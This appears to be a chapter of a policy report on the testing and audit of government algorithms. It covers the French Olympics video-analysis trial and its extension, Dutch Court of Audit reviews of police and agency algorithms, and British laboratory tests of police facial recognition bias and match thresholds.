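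Conditions around the cameras also changed after calibration. Staff had set up many cameras in fine weather, and heavy rain at the start of the Olympics forced them to switch some off. At the Gare du Nord, a major Paris station, the software flagged puddles and newly installed furniture as abandoned objects. At Vaires-sur-Marne it reacted to branches, animals and insects. Some cameras sent images over the mobile network, which could not always carry enough images per second for the software to work properly.

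The software sometimes classified people who were sitting or standing still, particularly homeless people, as abandoned objects, which was a more serious error than a false alarm about a bench. A laboratory would catch this error only if its test images included such people in similar settings.

Much of the system's behaviour also depended on choices users made after the laboratory tests. For each camera, they drew the zone to watch and set the threshold for an alert. During 23 days of preparation, 437 of SNCF's 662 alerts (66%) were wrong. Over 56 days of use, about 43% were wrong, although the software had not been retrained on those first tests. At a marathon in Cannes, the wrong-way detection was set up in the wrong direction, and the supplier did not correct it before the race ended.

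A review of the supplier's documents would also miss these problems. A supplier can truthfully document that its training data is varied even if the data contains no SNCF cleaning trolleys. Article 10 required a test in conditions similar to real use, but the law also tied operational use to particular events, most of which lasted only a few days. Users had about four months for trials before the Olympics. A better procedure would have certified the software and then required a short acceptance test at each site, with staged events and a pass mark. The same applies to the grid assistant, because a good result on a model network does not show how it will handle a particular region's lines.

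### Two readings of the results

Few alerts led to action. During the Olympics, RATP's staff passed on only 14 of 1,569 correct alerts to the security control room. The Paris police credited the software with one intervention, and SNCF credited it with seven, including those at trials before the Games. The state had committed about €886,000 to the software by early January 2025.

The committee called the operational benefit limited but real. It attributed part of the low count to the huge number of police, soldiers and volunteers at the Games, who would have noticed most incidents anyway. The software was most useful where few people were watching, such as railway tracks at night and a large uninhabited island at Vaires-sur-Marne. The heavy staffing is a fair explanation for the crowd results, but not for the fire and fall detection, which worked badly.

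Most users wanted to keep using the technology. The Paris police prefect told parliament in September 2024 that he was very much in favour, although one of his officers told the committee that the technology was "perhaps the future, not the present". RATP said it had halved its response time after an alert. It valued even the detection of abandoned objects, though most of those alerts were wrong, because a quick look at a screen can avoid closing part of a station. SNCF sets up a security perimeter around some 14,000 objects a year, so its staff may reasonably accept many false alarms to avoid a few closures.

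The police also wanted fewer restrictions. During the Games, a stone marten damaged fibre-optic cables near the Château de Vincennes three nights in a row. Before people reviewing footage identified the animal, officers considered using the software to watch the spot, but the cables were not clearly part of an event and the paperwork would have taken too long.

Critics worry less about error rates than about where the technology is heading. *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), by the French digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net, describes a strategy of small steps that makes surveillance permanent without a real public debate. It points out that officials interpreted the risk of terrorism or serious harm broadly enough to cover Taylor Swift concerts and ordinary football matches. France's human rights commission, the CNCDH (2024), also warned of automation bias, which could reduce staff to carrying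 out the software's instructions. RATP's staff showed little sign of this, setting aside 99% of even the correct alerts, but they were working in a closely watched trial.

### From a trial to 2030

The experiment was due to end on 31 March 2025. Parliament tried to extend it through a law on transport security, but the Constitutional Council struck out the extension on 24 April 2025. As La Quadrature du Net (2025) explained in a later submission to the Council, the judges found that the extension had no link, even an indirect one, to the original bill. The objection was procedural, so parliament could try again in a more suitable law.

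The law on the 2030 Winter Olympics, whose final text the Senate adopted in February 2026, renewed the video analysis experiment until 2027. In the Assemblée nationale's law committee, a supporter of the extension argued that the first trial had been too short to judge the technology. *Amendement N° CL7* (Allemand, Saulignac and colleagues, 2025) proposed deleting the extension, but the committee rejected the amendment.

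Parliament extended it again a few months later, in a public-order law known as RIPOST. Under the Senate's version, permission to use the software at a permanent site would have lasted as long as the permission for the cameras themselves. *Amendement N°847* (Ciotti, Allegret-Pilot and colleagues, 2026) would have restored that version, but the final law is stricter. The Constitutional Council upheld most of the law on 14 August 2026 (RTL, 2026).

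According to La Quadrature du Net, Article 50 of the RIPOST law now lets the experiment run until 2030. It also allows use of the software around buildings and public places that are permanently or exceptionally exposed to terrorism or serious harm, even when no event is taking place. Authorisations for these sites can last three months, and prefects can renew them for as long as the threat persists.

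The evaluation offers a technical argument for this change, since it found that the software worked better when staff had weeks to adjust it to one place. But the Council had approved the original experiment partly because it was limited to particular events and short periods. In September 2026, the Interior Minister's list of permanent sites was still unknown, as was whether the evaluation committee would continue.

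## The Dutch Court of Audit's examination of government algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) examines algorithms that government bodies already use. It is a permanent state auditor that checks ministries' spending and operations every year and reports to parliament, much as the Government Accountability Office does in the United States. It has no say in whether an agency may start using an algorithm, and citizens have often been dealing with the results for years before the court examines it.

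### The questions and the evidence

The Netherlands Court of Audit introduced its method in *Understanding algorithms* (2021). According to its later report, *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the government had no set of basic requirements for algorithms, so the Court drew one up in consultation with many agencies. Four of its five themes have their own questions, including 8 on governance, 24 on data and model, and 15 on privacy. The fifth theme, ethics, is covered within the other four, where most questions include a reference to human autonomy, preventing harm, fairness or explainability.

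The table gives one question from each of the four themes. The last column suggests what a police force might show the auditors if they examined the face search from the earlier example.

| Theme | Question | Possible evidence for a face search |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Does the organisation monitor the algorithm regularly? | Monthly counts of matches that officers later rejected |
| Data and model | Are the data representative of the use? | A comparison of the test photographs with the stills officers submit |
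| Privacy | Has the organisation carried out a data protection impact assessment? | The assessment, dated before the first search |
| IT controls | Does it change access rights when staff leave or change jobs? | The list of users, checked against the payroll |

Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), the full report on the nine algorithms, describes how the auditors reached their verdicts. The agency had to explain how it limited each risk and provide supporting documents. The auditors also interviewed staff. At least two auditors rated each control as effective, partly effective or ineffective, and the whole team then discussed the ratings. The agency could respond and send more documents before the auditors finalized the ratings.

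Next, the auditors rated the remaining risk as low, medium or high. An ineffective control meant a high risk unless the circumstances or another safeguard reduced it. An algorithm failed if it had a high risk on even one key element.

The auditors did not measure error rates. Under the framework, they check whether the agency uses performance measures and monitors the output, but there is no pass mark. The 2022 report summarises the results under twelve key elements, which include bias, outsourcing and backups but not accuracy. An inaccurate face search could therefore still pass.

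### Nine algorithms in 2022

The Court chose algorithms that affected many people or businesses and that it thought agencies were most likely to be using badly. The failure of six out of nine therefore cannot be used to estimate the failure rate across the whole government.

| User | What the algorithm did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Driving licence agency | Helped judge medical fitness to drive | Passed |
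| Fines collection agency | Matched number plates to names and addresses | Passed |
| Benefits data agency | Sent municipalities signals for welfare checks | Passed |
| State pension agency | Helped assess pension applications | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
| Benefits office | Helped assess rent allowance applications | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
| Enterprise agency | Rated the risk of applications for Covid support | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
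| Migration directorate | Searched for earlier registrations of foreigners | Failed on several themes |
| Identity data agency | Helped judge the quality of passport photographs | Failed on several themes |
| Police | Forecast where and when incidents were likely | Failed on several themes |

The three algorithms that passed were technically simple. One was used by the fines agency, which had a written agreement with the vehicle registry on the quality of the registry's service and regularly checked performance and faults. Two complex systems in the sample, the photograph checker and the police forecast, failed.

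The most common weakness, found at six agencies, was that they could not tell whether only the staff who needed access could see the data or change the algorithm. An unauthorised change to a pension algorithm could affect thousands of payments before anyone noticed. The Court had reported similar problems with government computers for years.

Of the nine algorithms, the photograph checker is the closest to a police face search. The identity data agency had left the checker's development and maintenance to a supplier, under a contract with no clear terms about the algorithm. The agency did not know which features of a photograph the software used, so it could not check whether the software still worked as intended or rejected people of some nationalities more often. A police force that buys a face search without a right to test it would be unable to make these checks either.

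### The Crime Anticipation System

The police used a learning model called the Crime Anticipation System (CAS) to forecast where and when crime was likely. It calculated the probability of crime in different areas from records of past crime, and did not identify individual suspects.

The Court's main worry was the historical data. If the police had watched some districts more closely in the past, they would have recorded more offences there, and the model would rate those districts as more dangerous. Suppose two districts have the same amount of a crime that officers only discover on patrol. The police spend 30 hours in one district and 10 in the other, and find one offence an hour. They record 30 offences in the first district and 10 in the second, so the model forecasts three times the risk in the first. If commanders then divide the next 40 hours of patrols according to the forecast, they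 will get the same figures again, and the forecast will look correct.

The police did not check for this kind of bias. They had kept nationality and similar variables out of the calculations, which removes one source of discrimination but does not correct for uneven patrols. They still collected data on nationality, which was more than they needed for the purpose. They had not carried out a privacy impact assessment, and they were among the six organisations that could not show who had access.

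The Algemene Rekenkamer did not find that CAS had treated any group unfairly, but it could not rule this out because nobody had checked. Comparing the forecasts with crimes reported by victims, for example, would have been a feasible check, because those reports depend less on where officers patrol.

### The replies

The State Secretary for Digitalisation accepted the audit and asked the ministries to have their information and data protection officers judge whether the six algorithms could stay in use while they were being fixed. Their answers satisfied her, and all six, including CAS, stayed in use. This was a reasonable way to avoid suddenly stopping pension payments, but it replaced an outside auditor's finding with the government's own assurance.

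Several agencies rejected some or all of the conclusions. The Court called the replies from the police and the migration directorate worrying and suggested that the responsible minister tell both to deal with the risks. It also defended its framework, which it had built from existing laws and standards such as ISO/IEC 27002 on information security.

The justice minister objected that the Court had assessed CAS under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's general privacy law, when the Dutch Police Data Act applied. The police had concluded that that act did not require an impact assessment for CAS. In September 2022, two members of parliament asked which conclusions would have been different under the Police Data Act (Mutluer and Van Baarle, 2022, *Vragen van de leden Mutluer (PvdA) en Van Baarle (DENK)*). In a reply published by the lower house (Tweede Kamer, 2022), the minister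 said nobody could predict this.

The objection has some merit for the privacy findings, but it does not explain why the police had not checked for bias or could not say who had access, since neither issue depends on the GDPR.

### The 2024 survey

In October 2024 the Court published a broader but shallower study, *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2024). It asked 70 organisations to list the AI systems they were using or had tried in the previous five years, apart from those for military or national security purposes. All of them replied, reporting 433 systems in total. Of these, 120 were in use, 167 were experiments, 141 had ended and the status of five was unknown. The police had the most in use, with 23.

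The organisations said they had assessed the risks of 132 of the 287 current systems, or 46%. They had not assessed 81, and did not know whether they had assessed the other 74. The 46% overstates how many were thoroughly assessed, because it includes everything from full human rights assessments to quick scans. The Court did not examine any of these assessments. The organisations did not know whether 42 of the 120 systems in use performed as expected.

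Only 22 of the 433 systems, or 5%, appeared in the government's public algorithm register. This percentage overstates the gap, because the total includes experiments that had ended and not every system has to be registered. But even if all 22 were still current, they would make up only about 8% of the 287 current systems. Government policy was to register every system with a significant impact by the end of 2025. The cabinet acknowledged in August 2025 that progress was still insufficient, according to Privacy-Web's *Kamerbrief met kabinetsreactie op rapportage AI en algoritmerisicos Nederland* (2025).

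The organisations also estimated how the EU AI Act would classify their systems. They put 215 of the 287 in the two lowest categories and only 30 in the high-risk category. They had not assessed the risks of a third of the high-risk systems. The Court pointed out that organisations have an incentive to choose a low category, which spares them the Act's strict requirements. Three organisations had software for comparing fingerprints, and they classified it as minimal, limited and high risk respectively. The Act classifies systems by use, and the three uses may have differed, but the example shows how much the classification depends on each organisation's own interpretation.

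Some of the organisations complained about the paperwork. One said its developers spent so much time accounting for AI systems that it could be paralysing. Others did not know when an assessment was good enough, and the government had no common method for deciding this. A short standard assessment with a clear end point would address both problems.

### A second police algorithm

Algemene Rekenkamer's *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (VI)* (2026), published in May 2026, covers another police system, the iTrechter ("trechter" means funnel). It searches data from sensors, such as cameras that read number plates, for patterns that may indicate crime. The police write a profile of suspicious behaviour, and the software reports a hit when a vehicle fits it. The auditors looked at how a motorway patrol team used the software. Its officers choose which hits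 to follow up, and they must see further suspicious behaviour before they can use their powers.

The auditors checked 48 risks and found that the police controlled most of them well or partly. A public prosecutor has to approve each profile in advance, and no profile may run for more than a year. The team discusses its profiles often and corrects mistakes quickly. The result is much better than the one for CAS.

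The police had again not carried out a privacy impact assessment, however, and this time the Court said that the law clearly required one. In written answers to parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2026), the Court added that about half the profiles it examined lacked an explicit justification for the personal data they used. The police had taken no measures against indirect discrimination. For example, a profile for cars that repeatedly cross the border at night might also pick out foreign workers on late shifts.

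The police did not record what the motorway team's hits led to. French railway staff had noted whether each camera alert was right, which allowed outsiders to calculate the share of wrong alerts. No such records exist for the iTrechter, so nobody knows how many drivers it causes the police to stop for no good reason.

The software was also so old that it could break down beyond repair, and the police had been trying to replace it for five years. Because of its age, they could not always show that it met normal security standards.

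### What the Court can and cannot do

The Court of Audit chooses its own subjects, whereas a certifier's client pays for the audit and decides what it covers. The law entitles the Court to the information it needs from ministries, and it has no contract with the vendor to lose. It also publishes failures by name, while a company that fails a certification audit can usually keep the result private. Police entries in the EU's database of high-risk systems will be closed to the public, so reports like the Court's may remain one of the few ways for Dutch citizens to learn which systems their police use.

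The Court can also check whether others carry out their checks. The Justice Ministry requires security approval for its computer systems as a preventive safeguard. The Court told parliament that in July 2025 only 12% of the systems the ministry considered high-risk had this approval. The minister blamed a staff shortage.

The auditors' legal right of access has practical limits. In 2022 they could inspect most of the models, but not the variables in the passport photograph software, because the agency itself did not know them. In 2026 they examined how the police managed the iTrechter but did not test the cameras that supply its data, so the audit would not have covered misread number plates.

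The Court cannot order an agency to stop using an algorithm. It can formally object to the way a ministry is run, which would put pressure on the minister. In 2026 it considered doing so over long delays in criminal cases, but held back because parliament had already demanded a plan. Parliament can demand changes, but its questions about CAS led to a legal argument about the audit.

There is a case for separating the power to audit algorithms from the power to stop them. The Court's 2022 report describes how the benefits office stopped using a risk model in 2020 because it did not comply with privacy law. The data protection authority had found the model's use of nationality discriminatory. Stopping it was justified, but selecting applications for checking without the model took more staff. An auditor that could stop systems would have to weigh such consequences, and might later have to audit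 the results of its own decision.

The more serious weakness is coverage. The Court has examined algorithms in most years since 2021, but only a few at a time, and each report describes a system as it was during the audit. DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reported that in February 2026 Justice Ministry inspectors found errors in algorithms the probation service used to estimate whether offenders would commit new crimes. The Court's survey of 70 organisations had not included the probation service.

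Infrastructure received even less attention. The survey included the national roads and waterways agency, the railway network manager and air traffic control, but no electricity grid operator, so it would have missed the control-room assistant from the example if a Dutch grid operator had used it. Only nine of the 433 systems were for maintenance, such as detecting faults.

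## British police facial recognition and its laboratory tests

Unlike the Dutch auditors, a national laboratory in Britain has measured the error rates of several face recognition systems that police forces use or plan to use, although no law requires such systems to be certified. The tests followed a lawsuit that a police force lost.

### The Bridges judgment

Live face recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, a set of photographs of people the police are looking for. South Wales Police used it in Cardiff on a shopping street in December 2017 and at a protest in March 2018. Ed Bridges, a local resident who was on neither watchlist, was present both times and sued the police.

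In August 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled for Bridges on three of his five grounds. It held that the rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras, and that the force's data protection impact assessment was deficient. It also held that the force had breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their work could discriminate. The force had never checked, itself or through an independent body, whether the software had an unacceptable racial or sex bias.

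The manufacturer kept the details of its training data secret for commercial reasons. The court found this understandable but held that the force still had to meet its own duty. The force also argued that an officer looked at every match before anyone acted on it. The judges held that this did not replace checking the software, because people also make mistakes.

The court did not find that the software was biased, and it considered the force's use of it proportionate. Since the ruling, police forces have had to make reasonable enquiries about bias, but the court did not prescribe a test, a pass mark or an assessor.

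### Actors and cadets in the crowd

At the end of 2021, the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, won a contract to test the NEC facial recognition software used by London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) and South Wales Police. Both forces already knew from tests by NIST in the United States that the algorithm performed well in general, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023). They wanted to know how it performed on their own cameras and whether it worked equally well for different groups.

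*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) describes the method. The laboratory recruited 405 people, mostly from agencies that supply film extras, with police cadets for the youngest ages. They joined the crowds at five real police deployments in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022. Each person walked past the cameras about ten times and had a barcode scanned after every walk, so the laboratory knew who had passed and when. They were not on the watchlists the police were using that day. The laboratory saved the video and later ran it against its own watchlists.

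Those watchlists included about 178,000 photographs that the Met had taken of people in custody. They were split equally between Asian, Black and White men and women, so that the makeup of the list did not give any group more chances of a false match. A real watchlist is much shorter, but a short one would have produced too few false alerts to study.

At NEC's default match threshold of 0.6, the software recognised people on the watchlist on 89% of their walks. With a watchlist of 10,000, it gave a false alert for about one in 6,000 people who were not on it. In earlier tests, an older version recognised 72% of people and gave a false alert for about one in 1,000. The Met, which had paused its use of live recognition, said the new results gave it the confidence to resume, as Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reported.

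The one-in-6,000 figure is an extrapolation. About 4,000 walks are too few to measure such a low rate directly, so the laboratory measured the rate with the full 178,000 photographs and divided it by about 18. This is reasonable, because false alerts rise roughly in proportion to the length of the watchlist as long as they are rare. But the figure depends on roughly a dozen false alerts, and Mansfield reports that only seven people triggered them.

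Seven people are also very few for comparing ethnic groups. The laboratory found no statistically significant difference between the groups at a threshold of 0.6. At 0.58 and 0.56, false alerts became more common, and significantly more Black people had one than Asian or White people. Mansfield therefore recommended a threshold of at least 0.6 where possible.

Age made a clearer difference. The software recognised 93% of those aged 42 and over but only 83% of those under 20, probably partly because taller people hid the younger ones from the camera. The cadets also attended on the busiest day. All five days were bright and sunny, so the laboratory could not measure the effect of rain or poor light.

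### A day on Oxford Street

A force can use the laboratory's rates to estimate how many correct and false alerts to expect. On the busiest day of the tests, about 38,000 people walked towards the cameras on Oxford Street in eight hours. If a force returned with a watchlist of 10,000 and 20 people on the list walked past, the software, at a recognition rate of 89%, should recognise about 18 of them and miss two. One in 6,000 of the other passers-by should cause a false alert, or about six people in a crowd of that size.

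| Watchlist | Wanted people who pass | Expected true alerts | Expected false alerts | Share of alerts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 | 17.8 | 6.3 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 1.8 | 6.3 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 26% |

Most of the alerts in the middle row are wrong because few wanted people were present. A force can therefore stop fewer innocent people by choosing places where wanted people are likely to be and by keeping its watchlist short, choices that a vendor cannot make for it.

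The College of Policing, which issues professional guidance to officers, suggests that the false positive identification rate should be below one in 1,000 in most operations. This is the closest thing Britain has to a pass mark for live recognition. A system that only just met this limit would have produced about 38 false alerts on the same day in Oxford Street.

The Met has reported far fewer false alerts in practice than the laboratory rate of one in 6,000 would imply. A press report reproduced by the AI Incident Database gives ten among 3.1 million images, compared with about 500 at the laboratory rate. A stricter threshold could explain much of the difference, since the laboratory recorded no false alerts at 0.64 or above. Shorter watchlists would also reduce false alerts. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black or from another ethnic minority. That deserves investigation,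 but ten cases cannot establish a difference in error rates without information about who walked past the cameras and who was on the watchlists.

In four of the ten cases, officers discarded the alert before speaking to anyone. A false alert can still be unpleasant for the person it flags. Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime, took the Met to court after its cameras misidentified him. He says officers detained him for half an hour while he proved who he was.

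### The Police National Database

To identify someone from a still image, a British officer can search the Police National Database, which contains about 19 million custody images. Police forces and other agencies run around 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

The 2023 study had also tested searches of stored photographs, and for every picture the NEC software ranked the correct person first among more than 178,000 records. But the laboratory had applied no threshold, and without one the software returns its nearest matches even if the person is not in the database. The study could therefore show that every group was equally likely to be found, but not which groups were more likely to be falsely matched.

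The National Physical Laboratory measured both kinds of error for the national database, which uses software from the German company Cognitec. Its *Facial Recognition Technologies* (December 2025) used pictures of 401 of the original volunteers and a database of about 180,000 photographs. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people in that database and 3,914 for people who were not. The last five columns of the table show the false positive identification rate.

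| Match threshold | Found, if in the database | All | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a match threshold of 0.80, about 10% of searches for Black women who were not in the database returned someone else. The rate was 0.4% for Black men and 0.1% for White women. Chance cannot explain a gap this large, but the exact ratios between groups are uncertain. The rate for White women probably reflects a single false match, and because the test included only 60 Black women, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 5% and 15%.

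At 0.90, the false matches disappear, but the software is better at finding some groups than others. It finds 98% of Asian subjects who are in the database, 91% of White subjects and 87% of Black subjects. A force that wants to treat groups equally therefore has to decide whether false matches or missed matches matter more. In a search for a suspect, a false match is usually worse for the individual.

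A false match puts the person whose photograph is in the database at risk, and usually does not affect the unknown person in the shop camera's picture. The laboratory therefore also calculated who would appear as the top false match if the searches followed the ethnic and gender mix of recent arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would make up 9% of those false matches, although they account for about 1% of the arrests. White men would make up 29% of the false matches, although they account for 69% of the arrests.

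The software was also out of date, at version 5.5 when the current version was 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Cognitec told the publication that its later upgrades had improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias. The laboratory's results do not apply to those versions, so they cannot be used to check this claim.

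### The reversed threshold

The police knew about the bias more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey reconstructed the events from internal documents in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian. In September 2024, police chiefs learned from the laboratory's findings that the software was more likely to return false matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered them to raise the threshold to a level that greatly reduced the bias.

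The following month, the council reversed the increase after forces complained that searches were producing too few leads. Under the higher threshold, the share of searches that returned at least one possible match fell from 56% to 14%, which at 25,000 searches a month is a drop from 14,000 to 3,500. According to the documents, the change had significantly reduced the bias, but "a once effective tactic" now "returned results of limited benefit".

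These figures do not show how many correct matches the police lost. With the laboratory's clear photographs, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about seven correct matches in every 100. If the same were true of police images, most of the lost matches would have been of the wrong people. But blurred stills tend to get lower scores, so a stricter threshold probably discards more correct matches in practice than it did in the laboratory. The forces could have found out by checking a sample of the lost matches and recording how many were correct.

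The police's main defence is that a match is only a lead. The Home Office says a trained user must examine the pictures, an investigating officer must check them again, and the police must look for other evidence before acting. According to the documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people the police questioned because of a false match. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Met's face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights.

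The defence also relies on the officers who review the results, but the laboratory tested only the software. The Home Office asked the police inspectorate, supported by the Forensic Science Regulator, to inspect the process and expected the work to begin by March 2026. A useful inspection would give officers pairs of pictures with known answers and count their mistakes for each ethnic group.

The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell the journalists which threshold was in use, but the Home Office had written that, at the setting the police use, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, the software reaches that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 and below. The police were therefore probably using a threshold at which the gaps between groups are large, though the Home Office described those gaps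 as occurring "in a limited set of circumstances".

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, had not been told either. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said that the office had learned of the bias only the week before. She called this disappointing, since the ICO regularly spoke to the Home Office and the police about their use of data, and asked for urgent clarification. In August 2026, Muncaster's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (2026) reported that the ICO had called on forces using face recognition to follow its recommendations.

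The delay was possible because the laboratory worked for the Home Office, which decided when to publish the results. The laboratory's measurements were still independent of the vendor, Cognitec, because it had no stake in the company's success. A regulator that depends on such tests needs a right to see the results as soon as they exist.

### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from the French company Idemia to replace Cognitec's. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes a test with the same volunteers and almost the same database. Idemia's scores use a different scale. The highest score for two different people was 3,051, apart from a pair of identical twins, and the lowest for two pictures of the same person was 3,981. At any threshold between those two scores, the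 software found everyone who was in the database and returned nobody for those who were not.

This is a much better result than Cognitec's, but differences between groups reappear outside that range. At a threshold of 2,010, the false positive identification rate is 5% overall, 9.1% for Black women and 3.6% for Black men. The differences between ethnic groups at this setting are not statistically significant, but the difference between older and younger people is. At a threshold of 7,727, the software finds 95% of the people in the database overall but only 90% of Black women.

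In December 2025, the Home Office accurately described the new algorithm as one that police can use at settings with no significant difference between groups. Its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) later called the algorithm "proven to be highly accurate and without bias", leaving out the condition about settings. As the Cognitec dispute showed, a force can lower the threshold when it wants more leads.

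Even at a threshold of 3,500, the police cannot count on zero false matches, because the national database is about 100 times larger than the one in the test. The test produced no false matches in 3,914 searches, so the 95% upper bound on the false positive identification rate is about 0.08%. On a database 100 times larger, the same software could return a false match in up to about 8% of such searches. Both figures assume independent searches, but the searches came from only 401 people, so the real uncertainty is greater.

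A larger database can also change the gaps between groups. Most false matches are between people of the same ethnicity and gender. Black women made up one sixth of the test database but probably make up a much smaller share of the national one, so their false match rate should rise less steeply than that of White men. The relative gap may therefore be smaller on the national database than in the laboratory, even if every group's rate is higher.

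The test pictures were also better than many stills from shop cameras, with faces in focus and about 200 pixels between the eyes. The laboratory notes that police may have to adjust the threshold to suit the quality of their images, and the system must be tested again at any new threshold.

### Live recognition in Essex

A test result also applies only to the product tested. According to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex police pause*, an accuracy figure circulated in connection with Essex Police came from the test of NEC's software. Essex used a Corsight product.

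The laboratory has since tested that product on the 2022 street videos. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports main figures almost the same as NEC's. At a threshold of 55, which some forces have used, the software recognised 89% of people on the watchlist. With a watchlist of 18,000, it gave a false alert for about one in 5,700 people not on it.

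With the same watchlist and a threshold of 50, the laboratory judged the software not equitable, although it had passed at a slightly different threshold. At 50, the false positive identification rate differed significantly between groups, and for the worst-affected group it exceeded the College of Policing's figure of one in 1,000.

At a setting of 55, the software recognised 94% of Black men on the watchlist but only 86% of White men. The laboratory did not find this difference statistically significant. A separate Cambridge study also found that the software was best at recognising Black men, and Essex Police's *LFR understanding the results* (2026) acknowledges that the difference in that study was significant. If the difference is real, a wanted White man is more likely than a wanted Black man to walk past the cameras unrecognised.

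The disagreement points to a weakness in the laboratory's criteria, which treat a system as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant. A small test can miss a real difference. At the threshold of 55, only three volunteers triggered a false alert even with a watchlist of 180,000, so only a very large gap between groups could have been statistically significant. A vendor would have a better chance of passing with fewer volunteers. A stricter rule would require the test to show that the gap is smaller than an agreed limit, which is easier to show with a larger test.

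### The plan of November 2026

On 4 November 2026, the government announced a new legal framework for police use of biometrics, face recognition and similar technologies. The announcement followed a public consultation that opened on the day the Cognitec results appeared. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) promises an independent oversight body that will take over and expand the work of existing ones, monitor compliance and enforce standards.

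Under the Home Office's plans, the watchdog will advise on standards, scrutinise the police and make recommendations to ministers about new technologies. Anything the police use will have to be rigorously and independently tested for bias by age, gender and race. A specific law will require face recognition to be proportionate and based on intelligence, so that officers use it only where they believe wanted people could be present. The government will consult the watchdog and then write a statutory code of practice that all forces must follow.

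In extreme cases, the watchdog could take enforcement action that might lead a court to ban a police force from using a technology. The watchdog would apparently have to persuade a judge, so its power is weaker than that of an EU market surveillance authority, which can itself order a product off the market. A court might still act quickly if the force had plainly ignored a duty to test.

The framework will be part of the Police Reform Bill. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the framework will apply to police and other public bodies in England and Wales that use biometric systems for law enforcement or certain safeguarding work. It would not cover the power-grid assistant.

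The bill was still not before Parliament on 17 November, when William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, published his reply, *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). He welcomed the plan, especially the new body's compliance powers and the possibility of adding future technologies. He had seen forces use live facial recognition in different ways and hoped that national standards would make their practice more consistent.

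But Webster also says the government has left open who will decide whether a particular application works and is acceptable, how national technical standards will emerge, and whether the new body will have enough money and expertise. These questions matter as much as the duty to test. The Cognitec software had been through a rigorous independent test, but the police still went back to the lower threshold because nobody outside the police had the job of setting a limit.

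A stricter proposal is to let police use only technology that an independent body has certified in advance. This would stop a force from trying out a product on the public before anyone had measured its errors. It would also spare each force the cost of its own test. The November announcement promises independent testing but does not mention certification.

Such a certificate would be useful only if it specified the version, the range of thresholds, the maximum size of the database and the quality of the pictures. With a certificate for "Idemia face recognition", a force could still choose a threshold of 2,010. Certification can also delay improvements, because each new version has to go through the process again, but the police were still using an old version of Cognitec's software even without certification. A short trial with each force's own images would still be necessary, as the French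 experiment showed.

Members of Parliament have begun to examine police technology more broadly. The Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026), opened on 25 November, covers the government's plan to buy technology centrally through a new National Police Service. Central buying would make it easier to test a product once and choose its settings for every force, but it would also spread any mistake to all of them at once.

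### What the police face search needs

Today, a British police force can search the national database with a still from a shop camera without a judge's approval or a certificate. It must comply with human rights, equality and data protection law, and its officers must treat any match as intelligence rather than evidence. The table compares these duties with the government's plans.

| | Today | Under the announced plans |
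|---|---|---|
| Specific law | None; general police powers and other laws apply | An act of Parliament and a statutory code of practice |
| Testing for bias | Reasonable enquiries, under the equality duty | Independent testing by age, gender and race |
| Certificate | None | None announced |
| Maximum error rate for stored-image searches | None | None announced |
| Who can stop the use | The courts and the ICO | Also the courts at the watchdog's request |

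Idemia's algorithm, which the Home Office says forces can begin to adopt in 2027, will probably be the first practical case under the new testing duty. It has already been independently tested, so it may satisfy the duty from the start. The public will still need to know which threshold the police choose, how often the software returns the wrong person when searching 19 million photographs, and who must approve a change if forces again ask for more leads.

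## US federal agencies and the NIST framework

The White House budget office requires US federal agencies to test a face search before they use it, an explicit duty that British police still lack. But each agency runs the tests itself, decides what error rate it will accept and approves its own system. The better-known framework from NIST, the national standards institute, is only advisory.

### The AI Risk Management Framework

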